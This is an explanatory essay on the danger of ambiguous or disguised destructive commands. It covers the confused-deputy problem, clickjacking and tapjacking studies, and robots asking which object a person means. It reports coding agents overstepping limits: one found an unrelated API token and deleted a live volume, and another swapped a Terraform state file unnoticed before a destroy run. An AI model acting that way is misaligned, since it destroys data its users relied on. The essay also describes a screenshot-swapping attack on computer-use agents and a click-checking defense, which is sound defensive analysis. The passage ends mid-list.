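Some tools let the user choose an environment once and then apply it to every later command. This is convenient, but like the latching pedal, it leaves the setting in force after the user has stopped thinking about it. Naming the environment in each command is closer to holding the pedal down. The pedal experiments aren't evidence about AI agents, which get no muscular feedback, but removing the stored setting prevents both people and agents from relying on an outdated one.

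### The compiler that overwrote the accounts

A command can name its target exactly but leave implicit the authority under which it runs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' programs into machine code, was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a SYSX file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

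The billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on a target chosen by someone who lacks that authority.

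A check in the compiler would have been a poor repair. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere, or every file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to it. Banning only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy notes that the code was correct when it was written and became dangerous, without being changed, when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission.

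The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX, but it could not specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two sources, and the scheme did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the authority to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would supply another, for a file she was allowed to write to. She couldn't supply one for the billing file because she wouldn't have one, and the compiler would never have to look up a file name using its own permissions.

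Capabilities prevent a program from using its authority on behalf of the wrong person, but a program that holds capabilities for two files can still use the wrong one. They help most when each program receives only the few its task requires.

### One token, one volume and its backups

The PocketOS deletion involved both an incomplete command and too much authority. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, it happened on April 24, 2026, and the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, searched for an API token (a code that authorizes commands), and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

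PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted everything else the account could do, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that the company did not know this. Nothing had warned them when they created the token. Its scope was therefore hidden state for the people who stored it, well before an agent found it.

The deletion request identified its target only by the volume's ID. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one particular environment. The request applied to the volume and had no field for an environment, so nothing in it supported the agent's guess that only staging would be affected. The agent later admitted that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the ID. Neither Crane nor Railway establishes whether they did or whether the agent simply picked a live volume.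 A required environment field could have helped in either case. If the agent had entered "staging", Railway could have deleted only the staging instance of a shared volume and refused to delete a volume that was purely live.

The request also removed the volume's backups from view. Railway's *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats, but someone reading the request would not have seen that. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Customers arrived to collect vehicles from car rental companies that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

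In Railway's account, Abdelwahab says that the company also kept disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on April 27, which supports the claim that copies survived.

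The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane says users could not restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* describes a "project token" that works in only one environment, so Crane seems wrong about environments. He has a better case on operations, because the tokens users create for their own scripts differ in which resources they can reach, not in what they can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected a volume that existed only in the live system. But a token for managing the live site's domains has to reach the live environment, and it would presumably have allowed deletions there too.

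A capability for the domain settings would have given no authority over volumes. Qovery (2026), another hosting company, now sells a service in which a token's owner writes a policy listing the permitted actions and resources, and every request is checked against it. In dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a Railway user asked for a read-only token to give to an AI agent. The accepted reply was that none existed and that the user should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. Safety rules already in PocketOS's project settings did not stop its agent.

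Railway did change the deletion itself. Before the incident, a volume that a user deleted from the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and not everyone knew that. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that API deletions of volumes now had the same delay. It isn't clear how far this protection extends. In June a customer lost a live project while clearing out empty duplicates, as whoszsubham (2026) recounts in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*. The reply from Railway's side still described deletions through the command line and the API as immediate. The May announcement covered volumes and this customer had deleted a whole project, which may explain the difference.

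### A destroy command with no target

About two months before the PocketOS deletion, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free courses in data engineering, lost his course platform to a command that didn't name what it would delete. He was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real servers and databases it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything in that list.

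In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev (2026) describes adding a new website on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing the setup would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

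Grigorev asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. He thought this was logical and let it run. The command would have removed the duplicates if the newer file had still been in place, but the old file listed the live platform. The command therefore removed the platform's network, servers and automatic backups, along with its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

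Fortune (2026) traced the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after the missing file was back in place. Restoring the correct information made the command more dangerous, because neither Grigorev nor the agent considered how it changed what "destroy" would delete.

Afterwards Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. This prevents Terraform from building everything twice, but `terraform destroy` with no arguments would still apply to the whole setup, including the live platform. He also turned on deletion protection and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads each plan, Terraform's list of the changes it is about to make, and runs the command himself. He was considering separate AWS accounts for development and live systems, so that a credential for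 the development account could not reach the live platform.

Terraform lets a user destroy a single item by its label in the written description, but this would not necessarily have saved him, because Terraform uses the state file to work out which real item has that label. A label such as "main database" could have meant the duplicate under one state file and the live database under the other. To remove the dependence, the command would have to use AWS's own identifier for the database, which stays the same whichever state file is in the folder.

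### When a full name is worth the effort

An engineer who has to type the account, project and environment forty times a day will soon write a script that fills them in, and the script's defaults are ambient state again. Dix and Runciman's defense of the "current item" applies here too. A reasonable compromise is to let commands that only read data use the current project, but require the full target for commands that delete or overwrite data. Reading from the wrong project usually does little harm, and people delete or overwrite data less often than they read it.

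An AI agent can write the extra words with almost no effort, but it may fill in the fields without checking them. If it copies the environment from the same settings file that the short command would have used, the full command has the same fault and only looks more careful. The service can catch fields that don't match the credential, but not fields that match it and are still wrong. Someone has to get the environment's name from a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as the original request or a fresh query to the service.

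A valid, unambiguous ID can still identify the wrong resource. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer found that a database service would not start because two volumes were attached to it. As antjanlaban (2026) describes in *Postgress volume lost*, the customer used the API to delete one volume by its ID, but that volume held the live data. Adding the account, project and environment to the request would probably not have helped, since both volumes belonged to the same service.

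In a case like that, the only remaining option is to display the state. The pink screen, the joystick lights and the A320's mode labels suggest that people miss much of what a machine shows them, so the display has to be close to the action and show the fact that matters. For an agent, it has to be in the text or image that the model receives. An agent that sends requests directly to the API won't see a red banner on a dashboard. A service could instead require the agent to look up a volume before deleting it, and return a description of its contents. The service name and storage path wouldn't have helped distinguish antjanlaban's two volumes, because both were the same. The amount of data in each and the time of the last write might have shown which one the business was using.

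## How to stop others from disguising what an action will do

A "LIVE" label beside the "Delete" button helps only if the engineer can see it. Suppose she is logged in to the database administration page in one browser tab and opens a games site in another. The games site loads the administration page inside its own page, makes it transparent, and places its "Delete" button over a visible "Play" button. When she tries to click "Play", she clicks "Delete" instead. The browser sends the request with her login cookie, so it looks to the database service like an ordinary request from an authorized user.

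This is clickjacking. The browser, like Hardy's compiler, uses one person's authority on a target that someone else chose. A clickjacker deliberately makes a harmful state look harmless, whereas GitLab's two servers looked alike by chance.

### Three conditions for a genuine click

*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) lists three conditions that must hold before a click on a sensitive button can count as the user's own choice. The first is that the target must be fully visible. An attacker can break this condition by covering only part of the target, such as the recipient and the amount on a payment form, and leaving the "Pay" button showing.

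Second, the screen must show the cursor where it really is. A web page can hide the real cursor and draw a false one elsewhere, so that the user aims with the false one but the click lands at the real one. Third, the user must have had time to react. People need a few hundred milliseconds to respond to a change on the screen, so a page that can predict a click can swap in a different button just before it.

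These conditions don't cover plain persuasion. If a page surrounds a real Facebook "Like" button with pictures from a charity, some visitors will think pressing it supports the charity. They saw the button and meant to press it, so the browser has nothing to detect.

### Refusing to be embedded

The simplest defense is for a site to tell browsers not to display it inside other sites. Early attempts used scripts that checked whether the page was inside a frame (the area in which one page displays another), but attackers found ways around many of them. In 2009 Internet Explorer introduced a header called X-Frame-Options, an instruction that a site sends along with its pages. Other browsers copied it, with differences that left gaps. The `frame-ancestors` rule followed in 2014 and was meant to replace it. For the database administration page, one line is enough:

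`Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'`

The games site can then no longer load the page inside its own, so the attack on the engineer fails. But a "Like" button has to work inside other people's sites. The rule can list the sites that may embed a page, though Huang and colleagues point out that Facebook would have to list much of the web. The rule also covers only frames, so an attacker can still open the page in a separate window.

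Cookie rules instead remove the user's authority from the embedded page. A site can mark its login cookie `SameSite=Lax` so the browser doesn't send it when another site embeds the page. The administration page would then load in the frame as if the user were logged out, and clicking "Delete" would delete nothing. Chrome treats cookies this way by default, which protects many sites whose developers never thought about clickjacking.

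Sites built for embedding often have to opt out, because a "Like" button is useless if Facebook can't tell who pressed it. The browser also sends a Lax cookie when the page opens in its own window, since that is how people normally follow links. Some harmful clicks don't depend on a login, such as one that lets a website use the webcam.

### Comparing the screen with the real button

Huang and colleagues designed a browser defense called InContext for buttons that must work inside other sites. A site marks its sensitive buttons. When someone clicks one, the browser takes a screenshot of that part of the screen, draws the button on a blank surface, and compares the two images. If they differ, the user wasn't seeing the whole button, and the browser cancels the click. In a prototype built on Internet Explorer 9, the check added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click.

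An earlier browser extension, ClearClick, made a similar comparison for every frame from another site. It raised false alarms and then had to ask users whether they meant to click. InContext avoids most false alarms by checking only what a site has marked, but it doesn't protect sites that haven't marked anything.

The comparison ensures the first condition but can't detect a false pointer, because the images don't include the cursor. To find out how much that matters, Huang and colleagues recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analyzed the results of 2,064. Participants received 25 cents for an "interactive task" and learned only afterwards that it had contained a simulated attack.

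In the pointer test, a loud video advertisement played beside a "skip this ad" link. The page hid the real cursor and drew a false one. When the false cursor reached the link, the real one was over the "Allow" button of a dialog that gave the site access to the webcam.

| What participants faced | Clicked "Allow" |
|---|---|
| No deception | 4 of 68 (5%) |
| False pointer, no defense | 31 of 72 (43%) |
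| False pointer, custom cursors banned | 12 of 72 (16%) |
| False pointer, surroundings freeze when the real pointer comes within 20 pixels | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| The same freezing, with the sound muted | 2 of 70 (2%) |

(The percentages are rounded down, as in the original.)

Banning custom cursors keeps the real cursor visible, but the page can still draw a second one, and some people followed the fake one. Freezing the screen works better because the fake cursor stops moving and the user notices something is wrong. But the freeze has to start before the pointer reaches the dialog. When it started only on arrival, 15% still clicked "Allow", presumably because many had already begun to press.

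The drop from 4% to 2% is a difference of one person, so the study can't show whether muting helps. The 43% figure probably understates the danger to people who want to get rid of an advertisement, because only about half of the undeceived group tried to skip the video. If the same was true of the deceived group, roughly 84% of those who tried to skip it fell for the trick.

### Making the click wait

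The third condition needs a different defense because a button can be fully visible but appear only a tenth of a second before the click. Huang and colleagues asked people to double-click a decoy. After the first click, a window asking for access to their Google account opened under the pointer, and the second click landed on its "Allow" button. The attack worked on 43 of 90 people (47%), even though the real Google page could not be loaded in a frame.

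When the button ignored clicks for the first quarter of a second after it appeared, the attack tricked 2 of 91 people. A half-second delay reduced this to 1 of 89. When the button instead stayed inactive until the pointer had left the window and come back, the attack tricked none of 88. The differences among the three are too small to mean much statistically, but Huang and colleagues preferred the last version. Delays annoy people who click quickly, and an attacker can wait them out, for instance by asking the user to hold the mouse still for five seconds as a test of steadiness.

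Clickjacking made no measurable difference in the test with the study's highest success rate, 98%. Participants played a game in which they clicked buttons as fast as possible for a chance at $100. At some point, a "Like" button replaced a game button while a false cursor misled them, and 83 of 84 people clicked it. But 83 of 84 also clicked it in a version with no false cursor or last-moment switch, where the "Like" button simply appeared as the next button to press. People had learned from the game to click without thinking.

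Huang and colleagues therefore separately counted the people who clicked "Like" the first time their pointer entered it, without moving away to think. The attack succeeded on 92% of people by that count. Freezing, a delay after the button appeared and the re-entry rule together reduced this to 16%, and a further half-second wait each time the pointer entered the button reduced it to 4%. In that last group, 61% still pressed the button eventually, but many of them had seen it and decided to press it anyway, which no browser defense can sensibly prevent.

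### Buttons that are visible but go unnoticed

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, adopted the core of InContext in a draft. Under the draft, a browser would deliver a click to a protected button only if the button had been fully visible for a minimum time, 0.8 seconds by default. Akhawe, He and colleagues object in *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014) that a button can be on screen for several seconds without the user noticing it.

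They built five games that kept a "Like" button in full view for at least a second before the click. In one, blocks fall towards two holes in the top right corner of the screen, and the player presses the left or right mouse button to match. The pointer has to rest on a small "sensor" in the bottom left corner. During a pause, the game replaces the sensor with a "Like" button. The player, still watching the blocks, sees one fall to the left and clicks. This meets all the draft's requirements. Requiring the pointer to rest on the button for a while wouldn't help either, because the pointer is already there when the button appears and stays there until the click.

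Another game relies on practiced movements. Clicking an asteroid makes a mineral appear a fixed distance above it, and the player has only a moment to click that too. Players learn to click, move and click again in a single motion, which is hard to stop halfway. The game eventually places an asteroid so that the second click lands on the "Like" button.

| What the game exploited | Tricked into clicking "Like" |
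|---|---|
| Correcting a pointer that seems to drift off course | 99% of 71 |
| Poor vision away from the point of focus | 55% of 86 |
| Clicking on cue when an object changes color | 53% of 62 |
| Overshooting a fast-moving object | 29% of 79 |
| A practiced click-move-click | 20% of 90 |

The 99% figure is the weakest evidence here for the objection. The game that produced it briefly hid the real pointer and showed a false one moving in another direction, which violated Huang and colleagues' second condition. It got past the draft's protections only because the real pointer was visible again by the time of the click. Akhawe and colleagues accept that banning custom cursors near sensitive buttons would stop this attack, though the ban would cause some problems for games and video players. The other four games showed the pointer truthfully and still tricked between a fifth and just over half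 of the people who played them.

All five rates are rough. Akhawe and colleagues left out players whose survey answers suggested that they had clicked on purpose or wouldn't have minded, which removed 51 of the 122 in the pointer game. Huang and colleagues had asked the same questions but came to distrust the answers, because their logs showed people hovering over the button for several seconds and clicking it, and those people then denied it. Also, no comparison group saw the "Like" button without a trick. But even if the true rates were half as high, visibility and a delay would not be enough.

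Software that watched the whole screen for such tricks would need a good model of what people fail to notice, and nobody had one. Akhawe and colleagues thought that requiring a second click, in a place the attacker can't predict, was the only strong defense that also worked on touchscreens, which have no pointer to check. Facebook asked for a second click only when it already suspected fraud, presumably because a "Like" that takes two clicks is a nuisance. Deleting a database is rare enough that the engineer can put up with the extra click.

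### Attacks that need no frame

A new version of the double-click attack appeared in late 2024. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the attack failed on many participants because the pop-up often took more than half a second to load. The researchers had suggested that an attacker could load it beforehand behind another window, and the new version does much the same. A page opens a window that asks the user to double-click, perhaps to prove she is human. Behind it, the original window loads a page that asks her to approve an app's access to her account. The front window closes as soon as she first presses the mouse button, so her second click lands on "Approve".

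The approval page is in an ordinary window, so framing rules don't apply and the browser sends the login cookie. Published demonstrations took over accounts at Salesforce, Slack and Shopify. A site can protect itself by keeping sensitive buttons inactive until the user moves the mouse or presses Tab on that page. Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub already used scripts that do this. A slight shake of the hand between the two clicks might be enough to activate the button, so requiring the pointer to leave and come back is probably safer.

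Attackers can also use browser extensions to disguise what a click will do. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security researcher Marek Tóth presented such an attack on password managers at the DEF CON conference that August. A password manager offers to fill in a login or a credit card number by adding a small prompt to the web page's DOM, which the page's own scripts can change. A hostile page can therefore make the prompt transparent and place it under a cookie notice. When the user clicks to dismiss the notice, the password manager fills her details into a form that the attacker can read.

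The extension has put a sensitive button on a page that the attacker controls. Framing rules and cookie rules don't help here because no site has embedded another. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025), a security notice published in October, says that websites, extension makers and users would need to act together to eliminate the problem. None of the seven companies it lists had sent CERT a statement.

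Most companies had acted by then or soon after. According to a summary on the Privacy Guides forum, *Zero-Day Clickjacking Vulnerabilities in Major Password Managers*, LogMeOnce was the only one of the eleven products still fully vulnerable. LastPass planned no further changes, and 1Password had released a partial fix, with another on the way. 1Password users could now make it ask before filling in logins and other items, although they had to turn this on for some items. A forum summary is weaker evidence than a test of each product. 1Password's prompt helps only if it appears somewhere the web page can't reach, such as a window belonging to the browser, because otherwise the attacker can hide it too.

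### Taps on an app that nobody can see

The phone version of this attack is called tapjacking. A malicious app typically places an overlay on top of a sensitive button in another app, according to Android Developers, Google's guide for app makers. Android's usual defenses check for such overlays.

*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to disguise a tap without an overlay. An Android app can open another app's screen and choose the animation with which it appears. A malicious app can choose a fade that leaves the new screen almost invisible. The new screen is in front and receives every tap, while the user still sees the old one behind it. Nothing covers the sensitive button, so a check for overlays finds nothing wrong. TU Wien Informatics, the faculty where some of the researchers work, describes a demonstration game in which the player taps bugs to score points.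 The game invisibly opens a browser and lines up each bug with the spot in the browser that the attacker wants the player to tap.

The malicious app needs no permissions of its own, yet it could use the trick to get access to private data or even wipe the phone. In a test with 20 people, everyone missed at least one variant of the attack. Beer and colleagues also examined 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable, but they found no sign that any of them was using the trick.

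The browser makers fixed their part first. TU Wien reported that Firefox, Chrome and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, were no longer vulnerable, and it advised worried users of other phones to switch off animations. Android (2025) included a fix for versions 13 to 16 in its December security bulletin. According to MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), that flaw is in the code for screen transitions and could lead users to grant permissions unknowingly, which fits TapTrap. Phones without the update remain exposed. Another tapjacking flaw followed in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48634* (2026) traces it to a missing permission check in the code that arranges windows.

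### False screens for AI agents

A computer-use agent that works from screenshots sees the screen only through the software that captures and delivers them. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if that software is compromised. Their example is a security team's control panel with two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". The compromised software swaps the images of the two buttons in the screenshot. The agent decides to acknowledge an alert and clicks the coordinates where that button appears to be, which resets everyone's credentials.

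The attack needs only a few lines of code, and better image recognition wouldn't help the agent detect it, because the altered picture consists of real buttons in the wrong places. Rules that limit which commands an agent may issue don't help either, since "click at 450, 320" looks harmless without the screen. The demonstration used a script instead of a language model. The script clicked where a deceived agent would have clicked, and the reset dialog opened. This shows that the swap works mechanically, and there is no obvious reason a model would do better.

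Liu and colleagues use the term "visual confused deputy" for any agent that acts on a misperceived screen, whether somebody falsified the picture, the screen changed while the agent was reasoning, or the agent simply misjudged where a button was. Their defense is a separate program that examines each click before it takes effect. It makes two checks:

- It cuts out the part of the screen around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and forbidden buttons.
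- It compares the agent's stated reason for the click with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions.

If either check finds a closer match on the forbidden side, the program blocks the click. Both checks together take about 14 milliseconds.

The picture check and the check on the agent's reason catch different things. On the control panel, if an agent says "acknowledge the alert" but clicks the reset button, the picture check catches it, while the reason check misses it because the stated reason is innocent. A plain gray "Send" button looks the same whatever it sends, so in 20 such cases the picture check caught none of the dangerous clicks. The reason check distinguished "sending stolen API keys" from "sending the weekly status" every time.

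The largest test used 260 real screenshots from 26 professional programs, each with one correct click and three simulated misses. A combination that relied mainly on the picture stopped 87.4% of the misses and let through 88.8% of the correct clicks. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.915, which combines the share of misses caught with the share of blocks that were justified. That score depends heavily on the proportion of misses, and a usable agent would miss far less often than three times for every correct click. If only one click in twenty were a miss, the same error rates would make about seven in ten blocks false alarms. A user who sees that many will probably start to approve everything.

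In a smaller test with 13 scenarios, the program blocked all seven harmful actions and allowed four of the six safe ones. It wrongly blocked a legitimate "Send" and a deletion that the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven harmful actions was a real mismatch, in which the agent meant to click "Cancel" but would have clicked "Install Now". The program blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous.

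The checking program's independence from the software it checks matters more than these scores. The program has to capture its own picture directly from the display, because a picture supplied by compromised software would show "Acknowledge Alert" where the click lands, and the check would pass. The stated reason also reaches the program through software that may be compromised, and an attacker who controls that software could replace a suspicious reason with an innocent one. Protection against a determined attacker therefore depends mostly on the picture check, which fails on plain buttons.

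Someone also has to collect example pictures and descriptions for each workplace. When Liu and colleagues tested the text method with examples from a different set of tasks, it blocked every safe instruction. The program judges each click separately, so it can't recognize when a series of individually harmless clicks is harmful, and it doesn't read what an agent types. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data sent its command directly to Railway's API, so there was no button to photograph.

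## How to work out which object or outcome a person means

An agent can delete the wrong table because it has misunderstood its user, even if the screen is accurate and the agent has the exact ID of every object on it. If a manager tells it to delete "the old customer table" and two tables fit that description, it has to work out which one she means from what she says and does, and ask her if that isn't enough.

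### Weighing the candidates

A person tells a household robot, "Bring me that mug." A blue mug and a white mug are on the table, and the robot has no reason to favor either, so it assigns each a probability of 0.5. She also points, roughly towards the blue mug. The robot estimates that someone who wanted the blue mug would point this way with probability 0.6, and someone who wanted the white one with probability 0.2. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the matching estimate, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

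| Candidate | Starting probability | Probability of this gesture | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| White mug | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

Only the three-to-one ratio between the gesture estimates matters. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.1 would have given the same answer.

Words, gaze and earlier remarks each add another multiplication to the calculation. The scene can also change the starting probabilities. If she has been drinking from the white mug all morning, its probability should start above 0.5. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a robot that uses its operator's gaze to choose between similar objects. It also uses gaze to choose between parts of one cup, because handing a cup over and pouring from it need different grips. In one test, the operator looks from one object to another partway through while the spoken instruction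 stays the same. A household robot would have to judge whether she had changed her mind or was just looking around.

Multiplying the estimates assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the referent is fixed. But people usually look where they point, so her gaze may add almost nothing to the evidence from her pointing. If the robot also counts her gaze as three-to-one evidence for the blue mug, its belief still rises to 0.9.

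Sometimes an instruction names no object. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I'm thirsty", from which the robot has to work out that cups and drinks are relevant. The robot then has to think of possible outcomes, such as a glass of water or a cup of tea, before it can compare them.

### Common ground

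People leave a lot unsaid because they rely on common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. In the paper's example, two pianists need a great deal of common ground to begin a duet, and they have to keep updating it moment by moment as they play.

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how two people settle which object one of them means. The speaker offers a description. The listener accepts it by letting the conversation continue, or the two of them repair, expand or replace it until both are satisfied. They try to keep their joint effort low, so the speaker usually starts with something short. A manager can therefore reasonably write "the old customer table" to a colleague, who would reply "which one?" if it wasn't clear. An agent that guesses and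 carries on has, by the ordinary rules of conversation, told the manager that it understood her.

How sure the person and the actor need to be that they mean the same thing depends on what they are doing. Brennan writes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people aim to understand each other well enough "for the purpose at hand". Being 75% sure which object the person means may be enough to fetch a mug, but not to delete a database table.

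Common ground fails when the person and the robot see different things. Suppose a cereal box hides the blue mug from the person, and she asks for "the mug". The robot sees a blue mug and a white one, but she has no reason to think her words are ambiguous. The robot should estimate how likely she is to use those words given her view of the table, which makes the white mug the obvious choice. It is worse if the box hides the blue mug from the robot, because its list of candidates then contains only the white one. That mug gets a probability of 1 whatever gesture she makes, so the robot has no reason to ask which mug she means.

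Smart glasses create the same problem for computer-use agents. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wearer who is making a snack and wants an agent to add the same kind of tortillas to an online shopping cart. The wearer can see the whole package, but the camera shows only part of it. On 200 tasks, six models averaged 86.1% success when they received the final requirements as text, but 63.4% when they had to interpret live video and the wearer's own requests. Giving them the whole recording in advance raised the average only to 64.2%, so little of the drop came from information arriving late.

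### Choosing a question

A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different actions. If a person could mean either of two mugs, "Do you want a mug?" is not worth asking, because the answer would not show which one they mean.

Questions narrow the options fastest when they split the remaining probability evenly. If eight mugs are equally likely, a robot that asks about them one at a time needs 4.4 questions on average, while a robot that halves the group each time needs three. But a person facing the robot could easily misunderstand "Is it one of the four on the left?", since the robot's left is her right. Pointing at a single mug and asking "This one?" is slower but harder to misunderstand.

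Whoever words a question or request therefore needs a model of the listener. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues studied this in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014) with a team of small robots that assembled IKEA tables. The robots got stuck about once every two minutes and asked a person for help when they did. For instance, they might need the white table leg lying on a black table when there were other white legs in the room.

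A program that simply looks for the words that best fit the desired action will choose "Give me the white leg." It avoids longer descriptions because every added phrase is another chance of a poor fit. The researchers' improved program instead estimated the chance that the listener would understand correctly:

score = fit to the intended action / total fit to all the possible actions.

Suppose "the white leg" fits two legs equally well, at 0.9 each. Its score is 0.9 / 1.8, or 0.5. If "the white leg that is on the black table" fits the intended leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, its score is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The longer description scores higher even though it fits the intended leg slightly less well.

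The researchers showed online participants a picture of a scene with a robot's request, and asked them which of five videos showed the matching action. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| How the request was written | Picked the right action |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit to the action | 52% |
| Best chance of being understood | 64% |
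| Written by a person | 94% |

The program had only a few words for location, and many people confused a leg "near" the black table with one "under" it. That probably explains much of the remaining gap between the program and a human writer.

In a second study, 16 people worked on their own task beside the robots and helped when asked. Half heard only "Please help me", and 57% of their attempts to help were free of errors, compared with 78% for those who heard the program's requests. People satisfied 70% of requests within a minute in the first group and 80% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Tellex and colleagues did not test the fixed templates in person, so this study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from modeling the listener. Some participants answered the robots with questions, but the robots could not reply.

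If an agent asks the manager "Which old customer table?", she may not know there are two, so the question has the same problem as the robot's "Help me". She can answer much more easily if the agent asks, "Do you mean customers_2019, which nobody has changed since March, or customers_backup, which changed yesterday?"

### A robot that asks only when it is unsure

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, built a robot that decides when to ask a person which item she wants. It stood at a table with two bowls, two markers and two spoons, and each pair was identical except for position. The robot updated its belief about the item from the person's words and from where she pointed. It could also point at an item and ask "This one?" The program awarded 10 points for choosing the right item and subtracted 12.5 for a wrong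 one, 6 for a question and 1 for waiting. It looked two steps ahead to choose the action with the highest expected total.

The program also treated answers as evidence, assuming that people answer truthfully 99% of the time. If the robot with the two mugs asks about the blue one and hears "no", the product for the blue mug is 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075, and the product for the white mug is 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475. Its belief that the person means the white mug rises to 97%, so it can fetch that mug without asking again.

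Sixteen people each made 54 requests. For half of the requests, the items were 45 cm apart and the person stood close to the table. For the other half, the items were 15 cm apart and the person stood 3.2 meters away. From there, the two spoons were less than 3 degrees apart, and the program allowed for a typical pointing error of nearly 9 degrees, so pointing could barely help the program tell them apart.

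The robot used each of three strategies for 18 requests. In the first, it never asked questions. In the second, it always asked at least one and continued until its confidence level reached 95%. In the third, it asked when its program rated a question as worthwhile. With the items close together, asking selectively was on average 11.1% more accurate than never asking, and was about a second faster than always asking. With the items far apart, all three strategies were more than 97% accurate, and always asking took 3.3 seconds longer than asking selectively.

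Always asking was less accurate than asking selectively even in the crowded layout, although the difference there could be due to chance. Whitney and colleagues found that the speech recognizer sometimes transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question was another opportunity for error.

Six of the 16 people wrongly believed afterwards that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of the bowl". The program considered each word separately, so "the spoon to the left of the bowl" counted as evidence for the bowls as well as the spoons, and the robot's questions then cleared up the confusion. This is a failure of common ground about what the robot can do. The misunderstanding did no harm here, but a user who trusts the robot with such phrases may rely on them later, when it is confident enough not to ask.

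### KnowNo: setting the threshold from examples

Whitney and colleagues knew all six items in advance and could write down how people refer to them. A robot that takes open-ended instructions has no such list. It can use a language model to suggest what the person might mean, but language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that decides when to ask without trusting the model's confidence. In one example, the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

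1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is high enough.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help, normally by offering the person the remaining options.

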